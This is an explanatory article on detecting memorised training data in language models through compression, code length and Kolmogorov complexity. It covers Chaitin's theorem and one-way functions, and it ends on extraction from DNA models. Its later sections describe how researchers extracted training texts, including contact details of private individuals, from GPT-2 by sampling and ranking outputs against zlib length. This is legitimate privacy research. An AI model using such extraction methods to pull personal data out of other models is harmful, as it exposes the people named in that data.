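# Using compression and description length to detect memorised content in language models

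## What does compression have to do with memorisation?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents by adjusting its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns those documents a higher probability. Most of what a model learns is general, such as spelling, grammar and the usual layout of an address, but models also learn some passages of their training data well enough to reproduce them word for word. These can include phone numbers and other personal details, as Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues describe in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023). Researchers call this memorisation. It matters for privacy and for copyright, where a court may want to know whether a model contains a work or only learned from it.

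We can't search a language model's weights for a sentence the way we search a file, but compression offers an indirect way to check what the model has stored. A compressor rewrites a file in fewer bits so that a matching decompressor can restore it exactly. A language model can do this job, and if one text comes out far shorter than expected, the model may hold a copy, with the few remaining bits only pointing to it. Defining "shorter than expected" precisely requires some information theory.

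### From next-token probabilities to bits

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. The model can also be used to calculate the probability of a text it did not write, which is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it.

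Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns that probability into a string of bits. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into one piece per vocabulary token, with each piece's width equal to the token's probability. It keeps the piece for the actual first token, cuts that piece again using the model's probabilities for the second token, and so on. It then outputs, in binary, a number inside the last interval. The decoder has the same model, so it makes the same cuts and sees which piece the number falls in at each step.

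Here is the procedure on a five-token text, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Bits (−log₂ p) | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| cat | 1/8 | 3 | 0.5625 to 0.59375 |
| sat | 1/2 | 1 | 0.578125 to 0.59375 |
| down | 1/4 | 2 | 0.578125 to 0.58203125 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 | 0.580078125 to 0.58203125 |

The last interval is 1/512 wide, the product of the five probabilities. The nine binary digits 100101001 are enough to specify a number in that interval, whatever digits follow, and 9 is −log₂(1/512). Without a model, each token from a vocabulary of 65,536 would take 16 bits, so the five-token sentence would take 80 bits.

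Real probabilities are not exact powers of one half, so the intervals don't line up with binary fractions, but this wastes very little space. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that the arithmetic code of any text is at most 2 bits longer than −log₂ of the text's probability, however long the text is. So in practice, researchers don't run the encoder. They add up −log₂ p over the tokens and call the sum the text's code length under the model.

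Now suppose a second model was trained on a collection in which this sentence appeared a thousand times. It still assigns "The" a probability of 1/4, since many sentences start that way, but it assigns each later token 0.98. The code length falls to 2 + 4 × 0.029, or about 2.1 bits. The code is seven bits shorter, and the decoder can only be getting the missing information from the weights.

As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), ordinary language-model training minimises the average code length of the training data, so it already trains the model to compress. A model can lower that code length by learning grammar better or by storing a copy of the text, and the training objective rewards both equally.

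The same paper shows how hard it is to tell these apart from a compression rate alone. On the first gigabyte of an English Wikipedia dump, the standard compressor gzip produced a file 32.3% of the original size. Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, reached 8.3%. Some of that gap surely comes from the model's command of English and of encyclopaedia style, but its training data included Wikipedia, so some may come from particular articles stored in its weights. The 8.3% figure doesn't show how much comes from each. On random data, which has no style to learn and no earlier copy to store, Chinchilla's output was 100.8% of the original size.

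### How many bits does a text need?

A code length is relative to a model. To say that a text's code is shorter than it should be, we need to know how many bits the text requires in the first place. Claude Shannon's information theory (1948) does not quite tell us this, because Shannon's entropy is the average number of bits per message from a source with known probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi, in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008), quote Andrei Kolmogorov's remark that this approach works for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but that it is unclear how to apply it to a single novel. A novel is one object with no obvious probabilistic source.

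In the 1960s Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure of the complexity of individual objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row. A program can print these with a loop, which needs a fixed amount of program text plus about 14 bits to specify the number 10,000. A program can also print any text by quoting it in full, so K(x) is never much more than the length of x.

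Most strings are near that upper end because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs. Fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can have a program more than k bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a million can have a program more than 20 bits shorter.

The complexity of a string x depends on the programming language, but only by a bounded amount. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. The LISP complexity of x is therefore at most the Java complexity plus the length of the compiler, which does not depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction. This result is called the invariance theorem. The added constant is harmless for long strings, as Bédard notes in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), but it is a problem for short ones. A fifty-character quotation occupies 400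 bits and a compiler occupies many thousands, so a claim that the quotation has a complexity of, for example, 212 bits means very little by itself.

The form that matters most for memorisation is conditional. K(x | M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the program may also read M, free of charge. Let M be a model's weights. One such program consists of an arithmetic decoder, instructions for running the network, and the arithmetic code of x. This gives

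K(x | M) ≤ −log₂ p_M(x) + 2 + c,

where p_M(x) is the probability of x under the model and c is the length of the decoder and the running instructions, the same for every text.

The inequality holds in only one direction, and the gap can be large. Mazor and colleagues show this by assuming, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. They construct sources of text that an efficient compressor can encode in the fewest bits possible on average, while every efficient next-token model uses extra bits in proportion to the text's length. A long code length under a model is therefore weak evidence that no short description exists. Computing K directly can't settle the matter either, because no program computes it for every text.

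### Charging for the model

Leaving M out of the bit count assumes that the recipient already has the model's weights. If not, the weights have to be sent too. Jorma Rissanen built a theory of statistical inference, the minimum description length principle, that includes the bits for the model. The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data with the model's help, and the principle prefers the model with the lowest total. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the two parts with astronomical observations. The first part contains the law of gravity and a few parameters, and the second contains the measurement errors, which no law predicts.

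Delétang and colleagues included the model's size in the compressed size for Chinchilla 70B. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. Including it raises the compressed size of one gigabyte of Wikipedia from 8.3% of the original to 14,008.3%, so the model is impractical for sending a single gigabyte to someone who doesn't already have the model.

Two-part description length shows how memorisation differs from learning a general rule. A rule of grammar adds some bits to the model part and saves bits in every document that follows the rule. A stored phone number saves its few dozen bits once and takes up about as many in the weights, so the total hardly changes. If we count only the data part and ignore the bits in the model, the phone number looks highly compressible. The detection methods rely on this effect, which is also the source of most of their problems.

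### Three older definitions of memorisation

Researchers had working definitions of memorisation before they applied compression to it. Carlini and colleagues split a training text into a prefix of k tokens and a continuation, and counted the continuation as extractable if greedy decoding from the prefix produced it exactly. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model outputs the number when given the first four words, the number is extractable with four words of context. This test is easy to run and explain, but its result depends on how much prefix the tester supplies. A 6-billion-weight model from the open GPT-Neo family completed 33% of the texts in an evaluation set rich in duplicated passages when given 50 tokens of prefix, and 65% when given 450. The weights were the same in both runs, so a failed completion may only mean that the prefix was too short.

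A broader definition counts a text as memorised if any prompt, not just the text's own prefix, makes the model output it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, attribute this definition to Milad Nasr and colleagues and point out that the prompt could contain the text itself, with an instruction to repeat it. A model that follows instructions well would then count as having memorised everything. They therefore require the prompt to be shorter than the text. This leads to the adversarial compression ratio, which is the text's length in tokens divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it.

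Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed a third definition, which is counterfactual. It requires training many models on random subsets of the data, some with the text y and some without it. The memorisation of y is the average score on y of the models that trained on it, minus the average score of those that did not. This definition comes closest of the three to what people mean by memorisation, since a text that any competent model would predict scores well in both groups and the difference vanishes. But it requires too many training runs to be practical for large models. Carlini and colleagues put the number at hundreds or thousands, and an auditor who has only one finished model cannot apply the definition.

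Compression offers a cheaper stand-in for the missing models. Instead of retraining without the text, estimate how many bits the text needs without the model, and compare that with how many it needs once the model is available. The difference,

K(x) − K(x | M),

is the information that M and x share. (Grünwald and Vitányi's exact definition puts the shortest program for M in the place of M, which makes the quantity symmetric up to a constant; the simpler form is off by logarithmic terms.) Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from this inference: if a text has a shorter encoding when the model is available, the model contains information about the text. They estimate the second term by the code length under the model.

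The phrase "information about the text" is deliberately broad. A model can have such information because it stored the text, or because it learned patterns of ordinary English that the text also follows.

### Three strings of 600 characters

We can compare three strings of about 600 characters each. The first is "ab" repeated 300 times. The second is a record of 600 fair coin flips, written as h and t, that appeared in the training data often enough for the model to store it. The third is a Shakespeare sonnet.

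We assume that the model encodes all three in few bits, and in the same way. The opening takes a few dozen bits, after which each correct token has a probability of about 0.99 and takes 0.0145 bits. The figures in the third column below are invented on that assumption but are realistic in size.

| String | Bits without the model | Bits with the model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ab" 300 times | 120 (a Python program) | 30 | 90 |
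| 600 coin flips | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| Sonnet | 2,300 (at gzip's rate for short English texts) | 40 | 2,260 |

The first string is no evidence of what the model stored, although the third column alone makes all three strings look about equally suspicious. The Python command `print("ab"*300)` produces it without a language model, in fifteen characters, or 120 bits. Since K(x | M) cannot be negative, a model can share no more bits with a string than the string needs on its own, which here is at most 120, whatever the training data contained. The 90 bits of apparent saving come mostly from Python's punctuation and the word "print". A language with a shorter way to write repetition would reduce that saving. This dependence on the language is the additive constant of the invariance theorem, which matters when the description is this short.

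Strings of this kind appear in real tests. As a control, Carlini and colleagues ran their completion test on GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on a different dataset. It still completed about 6% of the texts, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on them. The texts GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases. We should expect any decent model to assign such texts a low code length or complete them perfectly.

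The coin flips are the clearest case, because the counting argument above shows that no program is likely to describe them in much less than 600 bits. Bédard notes that the argument still holds when the program may read some other string for free. If the weights are fixed before the coins are flipped, the chance that they shorten the result by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The only plausible explanation for a saving of 570 bits is that the weights encode the flips or something computed from them. If the flips had not been in the training data, the model would have needed 600 bits or slightly more, as Chinchilla did on random data.

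The sonnet lies between these. Its 2,300 bits come from applying gzip's 48.1% compression rate on short chunks of Wikipedia to 4,800 bits of raw text. But gzip starts with no knowledge of English. A small model with 3.2 million weights, which Delétang and colleagues trained on a tenth of that Wikipedia file, reached 17.0%. At that rate the sonnet would take about 820 bits, though this is probably too low because Elizabethan verse differs from encyclopaedia prose. So of the 2,260 bits saved, about 1,480 could come from a general knowledge of English, which a model may have without ever having seen the poem. Only about 780 bits are left as evidence that the model memorised the sonnet itself.

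That leftover is roughly what Morris and colleagues call unintended memorisation, which is the information a model holds about a particular text beyond what it holds about that kind of text. Its size depends heavily on the reference model, which stands in for knowledge of English without the poem. If the reference model has itself stored the sonnet, the 780 bits drop to almost nothing, even though the audited model is unchanged.

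## Why can complexity be bounded from above but not from below?

In the comparison of three strings, the 120 bits for the repeated "ab" and the 2,300 bits for the sonnet are upper bounds. A Python program and a gzip file of about those sizes would reproduce the strings, but neither rules out a shorter description. Giving 600 bits for the coin flips, however, means claiming that no description is much shorter. That claim rests on probability, and no file or program could demonstrate it.

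### Running every program in parallel

Let x be a string of n bits. A program can always contain x and print it, so the shortest program that outputs x has at most n + c bits, where c is a small constant. There are finitely many programs of at most that length. We run them in rounds, giving every program t steps in round t, because if we ran them one after another, a program with an infinite loop would prevent the later ones from running. After each round, if any program has halted with x as its output, we write down the length of the shortest such program. Otherwise we write down n + c.

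Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, proves that this number never goes up from one round to the next, because a program that prints x within t steps also does so within t + 1. The number also eventually reaches K(x) and stays there, because the shortest program for x halts after some number of steps.

As an example, let x be the first 5,000 binary digits of π, written out twice. The round numbers and lengths here are invented.

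| Round | Shortest program for x found so far | Upper bound on K(x), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | quotes all 10,000 digits | 10,050 |
| 20,000 | quotes 5,000 digits and prints them twice | 5,150 |
| 3,000,000 | calculates π and prints the digits twice | 1,200 |

In round 3,000,000 the bound is 1,200 bits, and many candidate programs shorter than 1,200 bits are still running. Some will run forever, but one might halt in round 10 billion and print x. To know that 1,200 is the final value, we would have to know that none of these programs will ever halt and print x, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program halts. The correct value may already be in the table, but we could not tell from the procedure.

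Waiting longer doesn't fix this, because we can't calculate how long would be enough. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) says that the limit is reached after a finite number of steps, but that we can't bound that number. Vitányi adds that for any number of rounds and any error we accept, infinitely many strings will still have a bound that is too high by more than that error.

Knowing x helps surprisingly little in finding its complexity. Vitányi reports a result by Bauwens and Shen that for every length n, there are strings whose complexity takes about log₂ n extra bits to specify even for someone who already has the string, which is about as many as it takes to specify an arbitrary number up to n. He also describes a more encouraging result by Teutsch, that a fast algorithm can turn any x into a fairly short list of candidate programs, at least one of which prints x and is within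 a constant of the shortest possible length. But picking out the right candidate requires knowing which ones halt with x as their output, and the halting problem makes that impossible in general.

### Language models as program finders

Nobody runs the full enumeration on strings of a useful size, since there are already about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. In practice, anyone searching has to guess which programs are worth trying. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, used language models to make these guesses. They showed a model a sequence of bytes and asked for the shortest program that outputs it. They ran the program and counted the attempt as wrong if it failed or took more than five seconds.

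One of their examples is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits. It starts with about twenty arbitrary numbers, then counts up in threes, in ones and in fives, and then repeats a few of the opening numbers. Gzip's output is longer than the original. A language model with arithmetic coding needs 416 bits, not counting its weights. A program in a small language the researchers designed for such sequences needs 320 bits, not counting the interpreter. These are three upper bounds on the string's complexity, and only the lowest comes from a method that uses all the patterns.

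The test used Wikipedia text, recorded speech and human DNA, along with synthetic sequences the researchers made by running random programs in their small language. They prompted existing models to write Python and trained their own models, called SeqCoder, on a million pairs of synthetic programs and outputs. The table gives results for three models. The size columns compare the average correct program with gzip's output on the same sequence, so a value below 1 means the program was shorter.

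| Model | Correct on Wikipedia text | Size against gzip | Correct on synthetic data | Size against gzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.5% | 3.17 | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 1.94 | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.0% | – | 92.5% | 0.56 |

Even the correct programs for real data rarely captured any structure. In a sample the researchers read, over 95% copied the input into the program in some form. SeqCoder-8B did much better on its own kind of data, where it reduced sequences to 38% of their original size on average and beat both gzip and a language model with arithmetic coding, but it got almost nothing right on natural sequences.

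The synthetic results are the most useful here because the researchers knew that every sequence had a generating program. GPT-4o still failed to produce a working program for 55% of them, so a failed search by a capable model is poor evidence that no short program exists. Yoran and colleagues point out that the test has no false positives, because a program passes only if it prints the sequence. The prompted models date from 2024, and stronger ones may find shorter programs, which would lower the upper bounds without providing any lower bounds.

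### Most strings have no short description

The counting argument behind the coin-flip example proves that incompressible strings exist but does not produce one. There is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes 2ᵐ − 1 programs shorter than m bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2ᵐ strings have complexity below m. Setting m = n − c gives the usual result that fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits have complexity below n − c.

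With c = 7, over 99% of strings of any given length have complexity of at least that length minus 7 bits. In *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, Shen (2015) applies the argument to an advertised program that supposedly compresses every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size or less. The program can't work as advertised because there are fewer short files than long ones. Two different originals would have to share a compressed version, and the decompressor could restore only one of them.

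But the argument is about the whole collection of strings, and it doesn't identify which ones are the exceptions.

### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin showed that it is impossible to prove that a particular long string isn't an exception. His theorem concerns formal theories, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof. One example is standard set theory, in which mathematicians can do nearly all of ordinary mathematics. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) states the theorem for any formal theory that contains some elementary arithmetic and is sound, meaning that what it proves about complexity is true. For each such theory, there is a constant L such that the theory does not prove K(x) > L for any string x.

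The proof goes by constructing a program.

1. The program generates every possible proof in the theory, shortest first, and checks each one.
2. It stops at the first valid proof of a statement of the form "K(x) > n", where n is a number written into the program and x can be any string. It prints that x and halts.
3. The axioms, the proof checker and the search loop take a fixed number of bits, say 10,000. The number n takes about log₂ n more. If n is 11,000, that is 14 bits, so the whole program is 10,014 bits long.
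4. Suppose the program does find such a proof. The theory is sound, so the x it prints really has complexity above 11,000.
5. But a program of 10,014 bits has just printed x, so K(x) is at most 10,014. This is a contradiction, so the program never finds a proof, and the theory contains none.

It takes only 14 bits to specify that a string's complexity must be over 11,000. Multiplying this threshold, n, by a thousand adds about ten bits to the program. Shen compares this with Berry's paradox, in which a phrase of a dozen words seems to define the smallest number that no dozen words can define.

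The same construction works if we replace the theory with software. Suppose a tool takes a string and returns a number guaranteed not to exceed the string's complexity. If its answers could be arbitrarily large, a short program could run the tool on one string after another until one scored above 11,000, then print that string, producing the same contradiction. Shen's version of the result is that every computable lower bound on complexity stays below some fixed ceiling. A tool that returns zero for every string is correct, but no tool can keep returning higher guaranteed values for more complex strings.

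### What does the theorem forbid?

The theorem rules out proofs, within a fixed sound theory, of large lower bounds on the complexity of particular strings. Other statements about complexity are still provable. If K(x) ≤ m is true, we can prove it by running a program of at most m bits that outputs x and recording the steps. The counting argument can also be carried out within the theory, to prove that some string of a million bits has complexity of at least a million, but the theory can't prove this of any particular string.

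Shen puts the ceiling on provable complexity at no more than roughly 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and programming language. He suggests tossing a coin a million times and writing down the results. By the counting argument, the chance that the resulting string has a complexity of 100,000 bits or less is below one in 2⁸⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, so its complexity is almost certainly higher. Yet there is no proof in set theory that this string, or any other specific string, has a complexity above 100,000 bits.

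A sonnet's complexity is at most a few thousand bits, which may well be below the ceiling. If so, Chaitin's theorem does not settle whether a useful lower bound can be proved. The obstacle is then a practical one. To prove that a poem has complexity above 500 bits, we would have to show that each of more than 10¹⁵⁰ programs either prints something else or never halts. Mathematicians have managed this only for very small machines. For a text this short, the answer would also depend heavily on the choice of programming language.

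We could also try adding axioms. For a recorded string x of a million coin flips, we could adopt "K(x) > 900,000" as a new axiom, and it would almost certainly be true. But the axiom has to contain x, so the theory grows by a million bits. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, found that it takes about n bits of axioms to prove that a particular n-bit string is random. Twenty years later, *The Limits of Mathematics* gave an explicit figure for one version of the programming language LISP, in which axioms of complexity N can't prove that any specific object has complexity above N + 735.

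Chaitin drew a larger conclusion, that the complexity of a theory's axioms measures its power. He compared this to saying that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem. Raatikainen argues that this is wrong and gives a counterexample. He measures complexity by the size of programs' code numbers, which each programming language assigns differently. For any given theory, he constructs a numbering that gives the proof-searching program the number zero and moves the others up by at most one. With this numbering, the theory can't prove that any string has complexity above zero. It can still prove as much ordinary mathematics as before, so the ceiling can't measure its power. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, tries to vindicate Chaitin's reading using later extensions of the theorem.

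This disagreement matters little for questions about memorisation, because both sides accept that each sound theory has a ceiling. Raatikainen's example shows that the value of the ceiling depends partly on the choice of coding, much like the additive constant in the invariance theorem, so 100,000 bits is not a natural boundary between texts that we can certify and texts that we can't.

### Fixing the model and the prompt length

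Chaitin's theorem and the halting problem both depend on a language in which one can write any program and run it without a time limit. Prompting a language model is much more restricted. Suppose we fix the model, use greedy decoding and ask whether any prompt of at most nine tokens makes the model output a certain text. Each prompt produces exactly one output, and we can stop each run once it has produced as many tokens as the text has. There are finitely many prompts, so we could answer the question by trying them all. A lower bound on the length of the shortest successful prompt is therefore computable.

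Testing every possible prompt takes too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁹ prompts of nine tokens, or about 2 × 10⁴². The times below assume a system that tests a million prompts per second.

| Prompt length in tokens | Number of prompts | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |
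| 9 | 1.95 × 10⁴² | 6 × 10²⁸ years |

So someone with a moderate budget could prove that no prompt of one or two tokens produces the text. With a thousand such systems, they could rule out three tokens in a day or two. Each additional token multiplies the work by 50,000, so faster hardware soon stops helping. A clever search may find a nine-token prompt in minutes if one exists, but if it finds nothing, we learn only that this search failed, as with GPT-4o and the synthetic sequences.

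In principle, a mathematician could analyse the weights and rule out large groups of prompts at once. Chaitin's theorem does not prevent this for a particular model and prompts of bounded length. The difficulty is the amount of computation required, which better methods could reduce, unlike the uncomputability of K(x).

### A million bits from a 128-bit key

Limiting how long programs may run also makes the search finite. Researchers write Kᵗ(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is some fixed function, such as n². We can compute Kᵗ(x) by running every candidate program for t(n) steps, discarding those that haven't finished, and taking the shortest one that printed x. But the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of length, so this method is impractical for long strings. This raises the question of whether a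 fast method exists.

A string that compressors cannot shorten may still have a short description. Cryptography provides an example in the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that looks random. Suppose we pick a 128-bit key and generate a million-bit string x from it. Neither gzip nor a language model with arithmetic coding will shorten x, so both give it a length of about a million bits. But the generator's code and the key together also describe x. If the code takes 10,000 bits, then K(x) is at most 10,128, about 1% of the compressed length. The program also runs quickly, so Kᵗ(x) has the same bound for any reasonable time limit.

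Better compressors would not help if the generator is secure, meaning that no fast test can tell its output from coin flips. By the counting argument, any compressor shortens fewer than one in a million random strings by more than 20 bits. A fast compressor that regularly shortened the generator's output by that much would be such a test. So no fast compressor, existing or future, can shorten more than a tiny fraction of the generator's outputs by more than 20 bits.

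Every practical tool gives a length of about a million bits for both this pseudorandom string and a million real coin flips. That is almost certainly close to the true complexity of the coin flips, though we can't prove it. For the pseudorandom string, it is about a hundred times too high. Someone who has the key can demonstrate this in a moment, but someone without it would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, about 3 × 10³⁸, which is practically impossible.

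### Time limits and one-way functions

This example shows that an efficient way to calculate Kᵗ for every string would break pseudorandom generators. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) proved a much tighter connection: one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. One-way functions, which Mazor and colleagues assume to exist, are quick to evaluate, but no efficient algorithm can reverse them with a reasonable chance of success. Private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators are all possible if and only if one-way functions exist. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm, even one that makes random choices, gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the strings of each sufficiently large length n. The result holds for every polynomial time limit that is at least slightly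 longer than n steps.

One direction of the proof builds a one-way function from program execution. The function takes a length ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Reversing it on the pair (ℓ, x) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints x within t steps. If we could do that reliably, we could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first success would give us Kᵗ(x). So if computing Kᵗ is hard, reversing this function must be hard too.

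The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator, as in the example above. Its outputs have short, fast descriptions and random strings almost never do, so an algorithm for Kᵗ could tell them apart. But an algorithm that errs on only a small fraction of all strings might err on exactly the generator's outputs, since those are a tiny fraction themselves. Liu and Pass get around this by constructing a generator that stretches its key only slightly and preserves nearly all of the key's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm that is usually right can't be wrong on too many of them.

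Kᵗ could be hard to calculate for random strings even though the string's length is nearly always a close guess. For a million-bit string, this guess is within about 40 bits of Kᵗ in all but one case in a trillion. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than this kind of guess. The only hard cases are the rare strings that look random but have a short description.

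No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but the assumption is reasonable, and the security of most everyday encryption depends on it. Even if they do exist, Liu and Pass's theorem concerns uniformly random strings as their length grows, and it does not establish how hard it is to find a short description of a particular English paragraph. Neither this theorem nor Chaitin's follows from the other. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) distinguishes the two, noting that Liu and Pass's task is to find a time-limited description length, not to certify randomness without a time limit. It treats a quantitative link between this hardness and the limits on what formal theories can prove about randomness as an open question.

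Without a time limit, a text contains about as much information about a model as the model contains about the text. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a result by Longpré and Mocas that this symmetry fails for time-limited complexity if one-way functions exist. A short, fast program can compute a one-way function's output from its input, but there is generally no short, fast program that recovers the input from the output, even if the output determines it completely. A measure of shared information that uses only feasible computation therefore has to specify whether we start from the text or the model.

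### Does ordinary text hide short descriptions?

Pseudorandom generators don't usually produce poems or phone numbers, so for the texts that matter, the size a good compressor achieves may be close to the true complexity. Vitányi, who has used compressors to classify natural data, explicitly assumes that such data contain no hidden mathematical constructs like the digits of π and mainly have regularities that a good compressor can find. If so, the compressed size is not far above K(x). The assumption seems sensible for a sonnet, but it concerns where the text came from, and we can't confirm it by examining the text. Without it, the saving K(x) − K(x | M) is hard to estimate, because subtracting one upper bound from another can give a result that is too high or too low.

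A more precise version of this idea assumes that the data comes from a source in a known class of models. For such data, Bloem and colleagues, cited by Vitányi, construct a computable estimate of complexity, and the probability that it is off by more than k bits falls exponentially as k grows. This gives us lower bounds that are very probably right, but only if we know something about the source. We have to guess at the source of published text, whereas we know the source exactly when we generate a string by tossing coins, which is why some auditors plant random strings in the training data.

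## How is text found that a model encodes in unusually few bits?

Since K(x) cannot be computed, practical methods compare a text's code length under the model with an easily computed number, usually the text's size after ordinary compression. If the compressor can barely halve a text's size but the model encodes it in a few dozen bits, the model may have stored it.

### Searching GPT-2's own output

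Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, used this comparison on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The model's average loss, which is its code length per token, was only about 10% lower on the training text than on new text. A model can have such a small average gap and still encode a few training texts in very few bits, although many people took a gap this small to mean that a model had memorised almost nothing.

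The researchers didn't have the training data, so they used the model to produce candidates. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens in each of three ways. The first started from an empty prompt and picked each token at random from the 40 most probable. The second flattened the probabilities for the first 20 tokens to vary how the samples began. The third started from 5 to 10 tokens from other web pages.

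"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" first ranked samples by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. Since all the samples have the same number of tokens, ranking them by code length gives the same order. The top of the list included the MIT software licence and several hundred copies of a streaming site's user guidelines, both of which the model had memorised. It also included many false hits, most of which repeated a phrase such as "I love you" over and over.

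To filter out text that is merely repetitive, the researchers divided the number of bits the model needed by the text's length after compression with zlib, a widely used software library that works the same way as gzip. Zlib replaces a repeated string with a pointer to the earlier occurrence and gives frequent characters shorter codes. It has no training data, so it can't have memorised anything.

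They tried six rankings on each of the three sets of samples and picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each ranking. They searched the web for each sample, and OpenAI then compared the samples with the training data. These checks confirmed 604 distinct memorised texts among the 1,800 candidates. The table gives the number confirmed out of 100 for four of the rankings.

| Ranking | Empty prompt | Flattened start | Web prompt |
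|---|---|---|---|
| Code length alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Shortest code for any 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with a smaller GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with zlib length | 59 | 46 | 67 |

The confirmed texts included 109 news items, 79 log files or error reports, 46 that named private individuals and 32 with contact details. These figures come from a small sample of output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, so they don't estimate how much it memorised in total. They do show that the model's code lengths are far more informative when compared with those of a crude compressor.

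### Two ratios worked out

"I love you." written 64 times is 256 tokens, or 767 characters. Zlib stores the phrase once, followed by three instructions to copy from 12 characters back. With the header and checksum, the output is 26 bytes, or 208 bits. GPT-2 might need 30 bits for the first two repetitions and 10 more for the rest.

A 256-token paragraph of ordinary English has about 1,100 characters, or 8,800 bits. zlib would compress it to about 4,200 bits at the rate gzip achieved on short chunks of Wikipedia. If GPT-2 had not been trained on the paragraph, it might need 1,100 bits to encode it, or 4.3 bits per token. If GPT-2 had memorised the paragraph, 60 bits might be enough. The GPT-2 figures are invented but realistic.

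| Text | Zlib, bits | Model, bits | Model ÷ zlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you." 64 times | 208 | 40 | 0.19 |
| Paragraph, not stored | 4,200 | 1,100 | 0.26 |
| Paragraph, stored | 4,200 | 60 | 0.014 |

Ranking by code length alone puts "I love you" above the stored paragraph. Ranking by the ratio puts the stored paragraph first by a wide margin, with the repetitive text close to the ordinary paragraph that the model never saw.

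Subtracting the two lengths would work less well than dividing them. The difference is 3,100 bits for the unseen paragraph and 4,140 for the stored one, and most of each comes from general knowledge of English that zlib lacks. Division helps because zlib overestimates the length of most English prose by a similar factor. When Carlini and colleagues plotted perplexity against zlib length, most of their samples lay along a diagonal, and those far from it, with low perplexity and high zlib length, were more likely to be memorised. So the ratio can rank texts of a similar kind, but it doesn't estimate how many bits the model has stored about any of them.

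The ratio also helps less when the candidates are already similar. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) studies a task where a model generates several continuations of a passage and the tester has to pick the one from the training data. The true continuation did not always have the lowest perplexity, and using zlib improved the results only marginally. The improvement was probably small because continuations of the same passage tend to be about equally compressible, so dividing by their zlib lengths hardly changes their ranking.

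### Simple text that looks stored, and stored text that looks simple

The repetitive samples from GPT-2 are false positives, meaning texts with short codes that the model did not memorise. The problem is worse in DNA, which contains long repetitive stretches. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports 27 runs of a search for training sequences in the output of DNA models. The candidate from each run was the output with the lowest perplexity. No candidate matched the training data closely enough to count as a match, and 26 failed at least one of the paper's tests for repetition or low complexity.

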